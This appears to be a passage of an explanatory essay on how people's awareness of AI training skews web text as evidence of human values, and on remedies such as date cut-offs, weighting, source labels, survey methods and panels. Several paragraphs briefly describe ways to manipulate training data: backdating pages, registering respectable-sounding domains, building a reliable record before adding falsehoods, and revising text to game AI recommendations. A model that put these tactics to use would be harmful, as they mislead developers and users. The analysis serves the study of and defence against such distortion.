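Early mistakes also fade much more slowly if developers keep all the old text, as web archives do. Suppose each round adds the same amount of text to the collection, and a tenth of that new text is fresh human writing. By Hardt's formula, the remaining error after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-0.1}$. Halving the error would take about a thousand times as many rounds.

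In the cases above, people's real views stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study what happens when those views change. In their mathematical model, users pick their favourites from a generator's output, the developer trains the next generator on the picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the generator shows them. If the developer trains only on these picks, an output with a large enough early lead eventually crowds out all the others, and users come to prefer it. If the developer mixes in enough outside data every round, the process reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

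Applied to values, this would be worse than a bad measurement, because people would come to hold the view the model had favoured, and even a careful survey taken afterwards would confirm the error. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions, so the drift is realistic, but nobody seems to have shown that moral views on the web get locked in this way. The remedy would also need text from people the models had not already influenced, which is harder to find each year.

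### Data that suit one use and spoil another

People who adapt to an algorithm don't always make its data worse. Cen and colleagues show this with the example of a viewer who likes many horror films and a few comedies. Her platform sorts viewers into only three groups: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like everything. If she clicks on every film she likes, the platform puts her in the last group and fills half her feed with comedies, most of which she dislikes. So she stops clicking on comedies, even good ones. The platform then classifies her as a horror fan and shows her almost nothing but horror, which improves her feed and gets the platform more clicks.

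Suppose the platform considers showing fewer films that it classes as toxic, including many of her favourite horror films. From its data, it would predict that she would click less, since she has never clicked on a comedy. But she might switch to clicking on the comedies she likes, and the platform could get more clicks than before. Cen and colleagues prove that such forecasts can be badly wrong even when the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour, and even when the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one.

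Text about values could mislead a developer in the same way. Residents who think chatbots neglect cyclists might overstate their support for cycle lanes. A chatbot trained on their posts might then give cyclists about the right amount of attention, as the residents intended. But if the council used the same model to estimate how much residents want to spend on cycle lanes, the exaggeration would lead it to spend too much.

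This is a particular risk with web text because developers reuse it for purposes its authors could not have known about. A person adapting to a music player knows that it will choose her songs, but developers may use a post she wrote for the chatbots of 2024 to train a system that screens loan applications in 2028.

### People who mean to teach

Knowing about the learner can also make people's behaviour more informative. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that people demonstrating a task to a learner change their behaviour to make their goals clearer. Standard algorithms for inferring goals from actions learned more from these demonstrations than from ordinary behaviour, even though such algorithms don't account for teaching.

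*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) explains the difference with the example of a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. The robot knows that the pavement is always allowed, and it watches a person cross a park. If the grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who is simply walking, is equally likely to take either route, while a "pedagogic" person, who wants to teach the robot, always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

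Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, since a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary walker leaves the robot less sure of the right conclusion than it should be, while the opposite mistake can make it certain of something false.

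Milli and Dragan prove that this holds generally when the human and the robot share the same goal. Write $V_{TL}$ for the payoff they share when the person is teaching (T) and the robot assumes that she is literal (L), and label the other three combinations in the same way, with the person first. Then

$$V_{TT} \ge V_{TL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LT}.$$

The proof takes three steps. The robot that expects teaching is by definition the best response to a teacher, so no other robot does better with her. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. The literal robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching, so the robot that expects teaching does no better with that person. A learner that can't tell whether people are teaching it is therefore safer taking their behaviour at face value.

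They then tested the idea on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or cost points, so a learner had to tell apart eight possibilities. Ho and colleagues had told some participants that another person would learn from their route, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus. These participants visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked over safe tiles repeatedly. As the theory predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they weren't did more harm than assuming they weren't teaching when they were.

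The literal learner did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that not everyone taught as the theory predicts. In the teaching group, the teacher model described only 70% of people better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the learner designed for teaching to 90% and hardly affected the literal one. The mixture doesn't explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

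Milli and Dragan show that the obvious response, giving the learner a more accurate model of people, can backfire. A model can predict behaviour better overall but be worse at inferring the goals behind it, if its predictions improve for actions that already make the goal clear and get worse for ambiguous ones. Pretraining rewards language models for predicting text, and getting better at predicting what people will write does not necessarily make a model better at working out what they value.

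The case for reading web text literally is weaker than the case for reading a demonstration literally, because the proof requires a shared goal. The theorem gives no guarantee for a hotel owner who invents statistics about her rooms, because she doesn't share the traveller's goal, or for a propagandist who wants a model to take his articles at face value.

Well-meaning authors can teach badly too, because they have to guess how the model learns. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, found that people tend to underestimate the factor that matters most to an algorithm and overestimate the one that matters least. This bias grew with the algorithm's complexity. The paper also shows that such mistakes can leave the algorithm's owner worse off than skilful manipulation would. An author who writes for future models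 knows far less about them than these participants knew about their algorithm, so a developer can't assume that her attempts to teach will be informative.

### What people do and what they endorse

Whether people's display of good behavior distorts the training data depends on what the developer wants to learn. The overcautious drivers in Treiman's example spoil the data for a self-driving car, which has to fit in with other traffic. For a program that teaches learners how they ought to drive, their careful driving may be better data because, though less typical, it is closer to a standard they accept.

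The argument for using displays as evidence is that a system learning values from behaviour alone would learn people's lapses too. People lose their temper, break promises and waste evenings on their phones, and many of them wish they didn't. Someone who pretends to be generous at least reveals that she thinks people admire generosity.

But she reveals what she believes about her audience, and she may be wrong. In the example of A and B, a hundred people pretend to hold A because they think it looks better. If others read those posts and start pretending too, A could seem almost unanimous while half the population still rejects it. People can also profess stricter standards than they would accept in their own lives. Someone who demands that a politician resign over a careless remark may not want her employer to apply the same rule to her. An AI system that took such demands literally would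 enforce a standard that hardly anyone endorses.

The cost of a display helps to separate these cases. Suppose that a person gets a benefit $r$ in reputation from a display, that it costs her $c$, and that living up to the standard is worth $v$ to her. She makes the display if $v + r \ge c$, which means that

$$v \ge c - r.$$

If the nurse posts that hospitals should put patients first, $c$ is close to zero. Anyone who likes approval would post the same thing, so the post shows almost nothing about $v$. If she reports under her own name that her managers falsified staffing records, she may lose her job, and readers can infer that she cares a lot. The ultimatum players fall in between, because they gave up only a few cents but had no audience of friends to impress.

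A model that learned values only from people's sacrifices would learn mostly from those who could make them easily, since the same sacrifice is harder for a poor person than for a rich one. A fanatic may give up more for his beliefs than anyone else, which shows how strongly he holds them but not how many people agree. And some of the most widely shared standards rarely require any sacrifice. Most people think torture is wrong and have never had to give anything up for that belief, so a developer who discarded statements made without sacrifice would lose much of what people agree on.

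*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models people with poor finances who apply for a bank loan and can either fake their information at a low cost or improve their finances at a higher one. When banks get better at detecting fakes, more applicants may improve their finances. Faster retraining can instead lead to faking becoming prevalent. The comparison with learning values is limited because a bank eventually finds out who repays, while no similar event shows a developer which of two authors meant what she wrote.

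Clicks and other behavioural records are not a safe alternative, since people perform there too. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants in its music-player study browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods. Someone who skips a song she is embarrassed to enjoy may only be managing her recommendations, or she may want to develop better taste. The skip looks the same in the data, but it shows a standard she endorses only if she wants to develop better taste.

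Developers therefore have to decide what a system should do before they can call anything a distortion. If it has to predict people, displays are mostly errors. If it has to advise people or act for them, displays are useful but weak evidence of what people admire. That evidence is stronger when people give something up to make the display, or when they express the same standard to audiences that would reward different ones.

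### Web text was never candid

People wrote for an audience long before anyone trained a chatbot. They reviewed restaurants to seem discerning, left failures out of their professional profiles and expressed outrage that earned them likes. The effect of knowing about AI training should therefore be measured by how much it has added to these distortions, not by how far people's writing falls short of perfect candour.

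Nobody seems to have measured this, partly because there is no record of how candid web text was to begin with. A learner has some chance of recognising older distortions, such as bragging to other people, and allowing for them, because they don't depend on which model a company has released. Writing aimed at a model may be harder to correct for because it can change whenever the model does, so what a developer learned about it last year may no longer apply.

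The added distortion is probably very uneven. The experiments on diluted responsibility give little reason to think that the average author now writes for machines, but companies have an obvious reason to. Reputable publishers also withdraw from training data more often than unreliable ones. A developer who wants to know how nurses feel about night shifts may have little new to worry about, provided that the nurses who object to AI training feel much the same about their shifts as those who don't. The problem is much bigger for a developer who wants to know which hotels guests trust, because hotels are among the companies with a reason to write for machines.

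## Can the distortion be corrected?

A developer who knew how many people had withdrawn, and how many of the rest were performing, could infer what people think from the text. In the example of views A and B, 1,000 people are evenly split, but only 200 A-holders and 400 B-holders stay in the data. A quarter of those B-holders write as if they held A, so the text contains 300 posts for each side.

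Suppose the developer finds out about the withdrawals but not about the performing. She knows that A-holders stayed with a probability of 0.4 and B-holders with 0.8. So she counts each A post as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people and each B post as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, as survey statisticians do when some groups answer less often than others. Her estimate of A's share is

$$\frac{300 \times 2.5}{300 \times 2.5 + 300 \times 1.25} = \frac{750}{1125} \approx 67\%.$$

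The developer gave extra weight to 100 posts she thought A-holders had written. A plain count had given 50%, which happened to be right, so correcting for withdrawal alone made the estimate worse.

If she also knows that a quarter of the remaining B-holders are performing, she can correct for that before weighting. The 300 B posts come from the other three quarters, so the data must include 300/0.75 = 400 B-holders, which leaves 200 A-holders. Weighting gives 200 × 2.5 = 500 A-holders and 400 × 1.25 = 500 B-holders, so the estimate returns to 50%.

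Now let the share of performers rise to one half while she still assumes a quarter. The text contains 400 A posts and 200 B posts. She infers 200/0.75 ≈ 267 B-holders and 333 A-holders, and then

$$\frac{333 \times 2.5}{333 \times 2.5 + 267 \times 1.25} \approx \frac{833}{1167} \approx 71\%.$$

A plain count of the posts would have given 67%, so the outdated correction is worse than none.

The rates are also hard to find. Opt-out files show which sites withdrew, but platforms set many of them, so they are weak evidence of anyone's views. To measure how often people perform, the developer would have to compare what they publish with what they privately think, and a survey that did this would already give her the share of people who favor A. She would then need the corrected text only to learn other things, such as the reasons people give. And if she published her correction weights, campaigners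 would learn that a post for A counts twice as much as a post for B.

### Text from before people knew

A developer can avoid estimating these rates by using text that people wrote before they had a reason to react. People who reviewed hotels in 2015, for example, were not writing for ChatGPT, and learning of the policy today cannot change what they wrote then. A cut-off at the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, would exclude most reactions to chatbots but keep all the older kinds of display, such as bragging to other people.

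Training a model only on text from before a given date is practical. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes language models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several similar projects. One, ChronoGPT, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year. Its makers wanted to test financial forecasts without training the model on text from after the forecast date.

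The cost is that old text goes out of date. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of three large web datasets and tested it on the other years. They measured the excess loss,

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is how badly a model trained on text from year $s$ predicts text from year $t$. The excess grew steadily with the gap between the two years. It was also larger when the training text was older than the test text, which is the position of a developer who relies on old text. These models were predicting words, so the result doesn't show how fast values go out of date. But a model with a 2022 cut-off would know almost nothing about what people think of questions that arose later, including most questions about chatbots.

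Using much older text also narrows the range of authors. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of them, so its picture of the period comes mainly from people whose published books a university library kept, few of whom were nurses. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) warns that talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931, reflects the values of its texts and can offend its users. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, raises the more basic doubt that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. A 2022 cut-off narrows the range of authors much less, because by then hundreds of millions of people were writing online.

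Dates can also be wrong. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current one has information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering. Modern documents can carry a false date, and old books can contain later introductions and footnotes. These were accidents, but if developers were known to favour old text, a hotel or a propagandist would have a reason to backdate pages. A developer can guard against this by using the date an archive saved a page instead of the date on the page, since a copy that Common Crawl saved in 2015 can't contain anything from 2026.

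Even a reliable archive samples the web differently from year to year. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest year-to-year change in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover more sites and the number of websites in the datasets doubled or tripled. A developer who compared moral views before and after 2017 might mistake the effect of this wider coverage for a change in what people think.

Post-training can also reintroduce recent influences. Talkie's makers used Claude to judge its answers while teaching it to follow instructions, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period. A developer who took values from old web text and then trained the model on a current chatbot's judgements would have the same problem.

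### Weighting and filtering by source

Weighting lets a developer keep recent text but count some of it more than the rest. The simplest rule, aimed at the volume effect, limits how much any one author can contribute. In the town forum example, one supporter of the bypass posted fifty times and raised apparent support to 66%. If the developer counts one post per account, support returns to 50%. But if the supporter learns of the rule and spreads his posts over fifty accounts, apparent support rises to 66% again. The Chinese promotional network could already get around such a limit.

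Weighting can also partly make up for withdrawal. About half of the reputable news sites refuse OpenAI's training crawler, but hardly any misinformation sites do, so counting each remaining reputable site about twice would restore the balance between the two groups. But this assumes that the sites that stayed resemble those that left. If the large investigative newspapers have left and the local ones have stayed, weighting only makes local news count for more. Weighting can't help when every member of a group has left, because there is no data from that group to weight.

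Filters that score the quality of each page are unlikely to detect when a person is writing for a machine, because they don't reliably separate human writing from AI writing. Thomas and colleagues used a program that detects AI-written text to estimate that such text rose sharply in two of their datasets after ChatGPT's release. The average educational score of pages in one of them, FineWeb-Edu, hardly changed. This is partly because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that scored well enough to be included, but much of the new AI-written text evidently met that standard.

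Publishing a filter makes this worse, because anyone can then run a page through it and revise the text until the score improves. The most successful method for influencing AI shopping recommendations worked in a similar way, revising text until the rankings improved. Keeping the filter secret delays this, but then outsiders can't check whether it removes a political view or a dialect along with the spam.

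Some signs of a good source are more reliable because they are hard to fake, such as ten years of archived pages or a named editor who can be sued. A developer who relies on them has to accept that they favour established institutions over sources like the nurse's new blog, which may be candid but has no long archive or named editor.

### Telling the model where text comes from

A developer can label text by source and let the model learn how sources differ, instead of deciding in advance how much each source should count. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of every document for the first 90% of training. They used unlabelled text for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. The model had to predict the document but not the label.

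A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens of labelled text averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for one trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to catch up. Labels also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when they put the address of a trivia site before the questions, and 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Its writing was less toxic when they started it with Wikipedia's address.

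A developer could also try labeling every training document with its year. The model could then learn facts from recent pages, and the developer could ask it to discuss moral questions the way people did in 2019. This would reduce the need to choose between outdated and distorted text, although a model trained on text from every period might not keep the periods separate.

The labels do not indicate which sources are reliable. Gao and colleagues also tried meaningless codes in place of the addresses, and concluded that a label helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Addresses they invented, such as factquizmaster.com, also improved the answers. If a model responds to how an address sounds, a propagandist could influence it by registering a respectable-sounding one.

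Other experiments show that the kind of label matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), only web addresses sped up training, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, so the researchers knew exactly what there was to learn. Models trained with labels did worse on short prompts, which are common in chatbot use, because they were worse at working out the kind of text from a few words.

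Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying trust in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them, along with statements about who each alias referred to. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which stood for its source. Statements from one source always agreed with the answers, and statements from the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without any questions to check them against, and it made more use of those from the source that had been reliable.

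The difference was small, though it grew with model size. One result doesn't fit the explanation. When tested more directly on who the aliases were, the model did better with statements from a third source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source, and the researchers don't know why.

The model learned to favour text that agreed with the rest of its training text. This is a reasonable guide to facts when most of the text is right, but it could backfire for values. If half of B's supporters write as if they held A, a forum full of such posts would agree with much of the web, while a forum where people say what they think would look unusual. Websites that copy one another's articles could also make each other look reliable, and a propagandist could publish accurate news for a year to appear reliable before adding anything false.

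### Asking people in ways that protect candour

Dating, weighting and labelling all start from what people chose to publish. Survey researchers can instead ask people directly, and they have long worked on getting honest answers to awkward questions. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, which protects people by making each answer ambiguous.

*Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) describes the original design. Suppose that a researcher wants to know how many nurses have ever hidden a mistake. Each nurse spins a spinner in private. With probability $p$ it points to the question "Have you ever hidden a mistake?", and otherwise to "Have you never hidden a mistake?" She answers truthfully without revealing which question she got. If $\pi$ is the true share who have hidden a mistake, the share $y$ of "yes" answers will be about

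$$y = p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi),$$

so the researcher can estimate

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{y-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and 35% answering "yes", the estimate is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 20%. Nobody can tell from a nurse's "yes" whether she has hidden anything. The method fails at $p = 0.5$, because the answers then carry no information.

The added randomness makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 nurses, its standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for honest answers to a direct question. The researcher would need nearly six times as many nurses to match the direct question's precision, so the method is worth using only if it makes people much more honest.

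Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested whether it does. They had more than 6,000 online participants play a dice game for a two-dollar bonus that was easy to claim dishonestly, then asked them whether they had cheated. In one version, players privately predicted a roll. Since one in six predictions should be right, the researchers could estimate how many people had lied. In the other version, the computer recorded the roll, so the researchers knew exactly who had lied.

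They tested three later variants of Warner's method, and none did better than asking directly. Two failed to reduce false answers. In the third, the crosswise model, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question are the same. More cheats admitted cheating under this method, but more honest players also appeared to have cheated, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions or answered at random. Earlier researchers had praised the method for producing higher estimates, but they couldn't tell that some of the increase was false. An older review, mostly of studies done in person or on paper, had found that randomized response worked better than direct questions on average, so the poor results may partly reflect the online setting. According to *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024), Warner's design also suffers because people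 are reluctant to give an incriminating answer even when it is false.

People have to know how randomized response works for it to reassure them, and it protects them only from exposure. It gives a nurse who fears her employer less reason to lie, but an activist who wants to change what an AI learns can still give the answer that shifts the total in the direction he wants.

The Bayesian truth serum is meant to make honesty pay. Drazen Prelec, a management scientist at MIT, proposed it in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how other people will answer it. Answers earn more when they turn out to be more common than people predicted:

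$$\text{score of an answer} = \log \frac{\text{share who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}.$$

The average here is a geometric mean. If 50% of people answer A and the average prediction for A was 40%, each A answer scores log(50/40), or about 0.22. If the other 50% answer B and the average prediction for B was 60%, each B answer scores log(50/60), or about −0.18.

The score rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. People who hold opinion A usually give a higher estimate of how common A is than people who hold B. They therefore expect the group's average prediction for A to be too low, and people who hold B expect the same for B. Both can expect to score highest by telling the truth, even if they think they are in the minority, provided they expect others to be honest.

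Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested this in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of them invented. In one group, the top-scoring third won 25 dollars each. In the other, the researchers asked people to be honest and drew the winners at random. The scored group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid participants ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

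Participants had heard that the method rewarded honesty and that an MIT professor had published it in *Science*, which may have been persuasive in itself. But in another experiment, people who got the payments without an explanation also claimed fewer invented items as they went along.

Results elsewhere are more mixed. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of surveys on what people would pay for things, cites one study in which the method removed the bias for only one of the goods tested. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that honesty is not the only stable outcome, because if everyone expects everyone else to follow some dishonest pattern, following it can be rewarded at least as well as honesty. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when people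 already know how common each answer is. Announcing last year's results would therefore weaken the incentive to answer this year's survey honestly.

Neither method works on scraped text. Randomized response has to introduce chance before the person answers, with odds the researcher knows. A blogger who wrote about night shifts in 2021 had no such protection, and adding noise to her post afterwards can't make it more candid. The truth serum needs a fixed set of answers, a prediction from each person and a reward that depends on both. A blog post rarely contains any of these. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) connects randomized response with text, as a way to estimate a total for many texts without singling out individual ones. But it concerns the hidden marks that AI systems can put in their output, which can't show whether a human author was sincere.

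### Panels and written rules

If candour requires a known question and a known group of people, a developer can recruit a panel instead of trying to infer people's values from the web. The model would still learn language and facts from web text, but the panel would judge what it should do. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

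A panel's advantage is that the organiser knows who is in it. A random sample of 1,000 people who all answered honestly would usually put A's share within about three percentage points of the truth. The organiser can also easily limit each person to one answer, which removes the volume effect.

Selection remains a problem, because people who distrust AI companies may refuse to join the panel. If the population is evenly split between views A and B, but people who hold A accept half as often as those who hold B, the panel will put A at 33%. But the organiser has a list of everyone she invited, whereas a web crawl has no record of people who never wrote anything. She can ask a university to run the panel instead of the company, offer the refusers more money, or compare those who agreed at once with those who needed persuading.

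Panel members also know that they are training an AI, and in the ultimatum game that knowledge made people stricter about unfair offers. A panel doesn't remove this performance effect, but the organiser can measure it by telling a random half of the members that their answers will train a model and telling the others only that they are taking part in a survey. This means withholding the purpose from people who may object to training an AI. Some reactivity may help if the developer wants the standards that people endorse on reflection, because members who know the purpose are thinking about what an AI should do. Each member also supplies a thousandth of the answers, and so has less reason than a web author to think that what they say makes no difference.

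A written specification goes further by stating the values outright. Developers already write such documents and train models on them, as Anthropic does with its principles for Claude. Publishing one does little harm, because it isn't a measurement that people could distort by changing what they write. People who want different rules have to argue for them or lobby the company, and others can see what changed. Users can look for loopholes in the wording, but the developer can close them in the next version.

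A specification's legitimacy depends on the process used to write it. If a company writes it alone, the public can inspect it to see whose values the model has, but has no say in them. Stating a rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, as the experiment with the trading ships showed.

Distorted web text matters less under a specification, but it still has some influence on how the model interprets the rules. A rule to be fair, for example, doesn't settle what counts as fair when two nurses both want Christmas off, so the model relies on what it has learned about the word, mostly from the web. Worked examples, which a panel could help write, reduce this reliance but can't cover every case.

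### Paying contributors

Payment might bring back people who have withdrawn, perhaps including some of the photographers who left Unsplash. It works only if people know about it, and it also changes what they do in other ways.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, November 2026) shows how with a mathematical model. In the model, two photographers, one better than the other, sell pictures through a platform that also sells pictures made by an AI trained on both photographers' work. Customers differ in taste, and the AI can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for human pictures and another for AI pictures. A photographer leaves if her income no longer covers her costs, and the platform then loses her training data.

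Without payment for data, the weaker photographer can earn money only by selling pictures. The platform needs her data, so it keeps human pictures cheap enough for her to break even. Once it has to share its AI revenue with the photographers, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of human pictures and move customers to its AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

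The researchers illustrate this with a quality of 0.7 for the better photographer and 0.4 for the weaker one, and a 30% share of revenue for the photographers. Their formulas give these shares of all potential customers:

| Customers who choose | Before the AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker photographer | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| The better photographer | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
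| AI pictures | – | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Nothing on the platform | 45% | 0% | 0% |

The price of a human picture rises from 0.35 to 0.63 when the platform has to pay for data, and the AI picture costs 0.55 either way. Both photographers earn more than they would without payment, because their share of the AI revenue exceeds what they lose in sales. Customers are worse off, though the total gain across all parties rises. Payment can therefore turn creators from people who sell to an audience into people who supply data to an AI.

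The result depends on photographers being able to take their data with them. A company that keeps and uses old copies has less reason to protect anyone's sales. If the AI is awkward enough to use, the weaker photographer also gets some customers back. No one has yet tested this on a real platform.

In the model, the photographers' work stays the same whoever pays for it, but real contributors can change theirs. A photographer who has lost all her customers no longer has to please anyone who looks at her pictures. If the platform splits the money equally among contributors, she earns as much for careless work as for good work. If it pays by how much each picture improves the AI, she has a reason to tailor her pictures to whatever the platform measures. And if a developer pays for each text, people can use a language model to supply thousands. Payment could therefore reduce the selection effect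 while increasing the other two.

To learn people's values, it is safer to pay them for their time than for their text. A panel member who gets the same fee whatever she answers has no financial reason to prefer A or B. But she also has no financial reason to think hard about the question. A bonus based on the truth serum could help with that, as long as panel members don't coordinate their answers.
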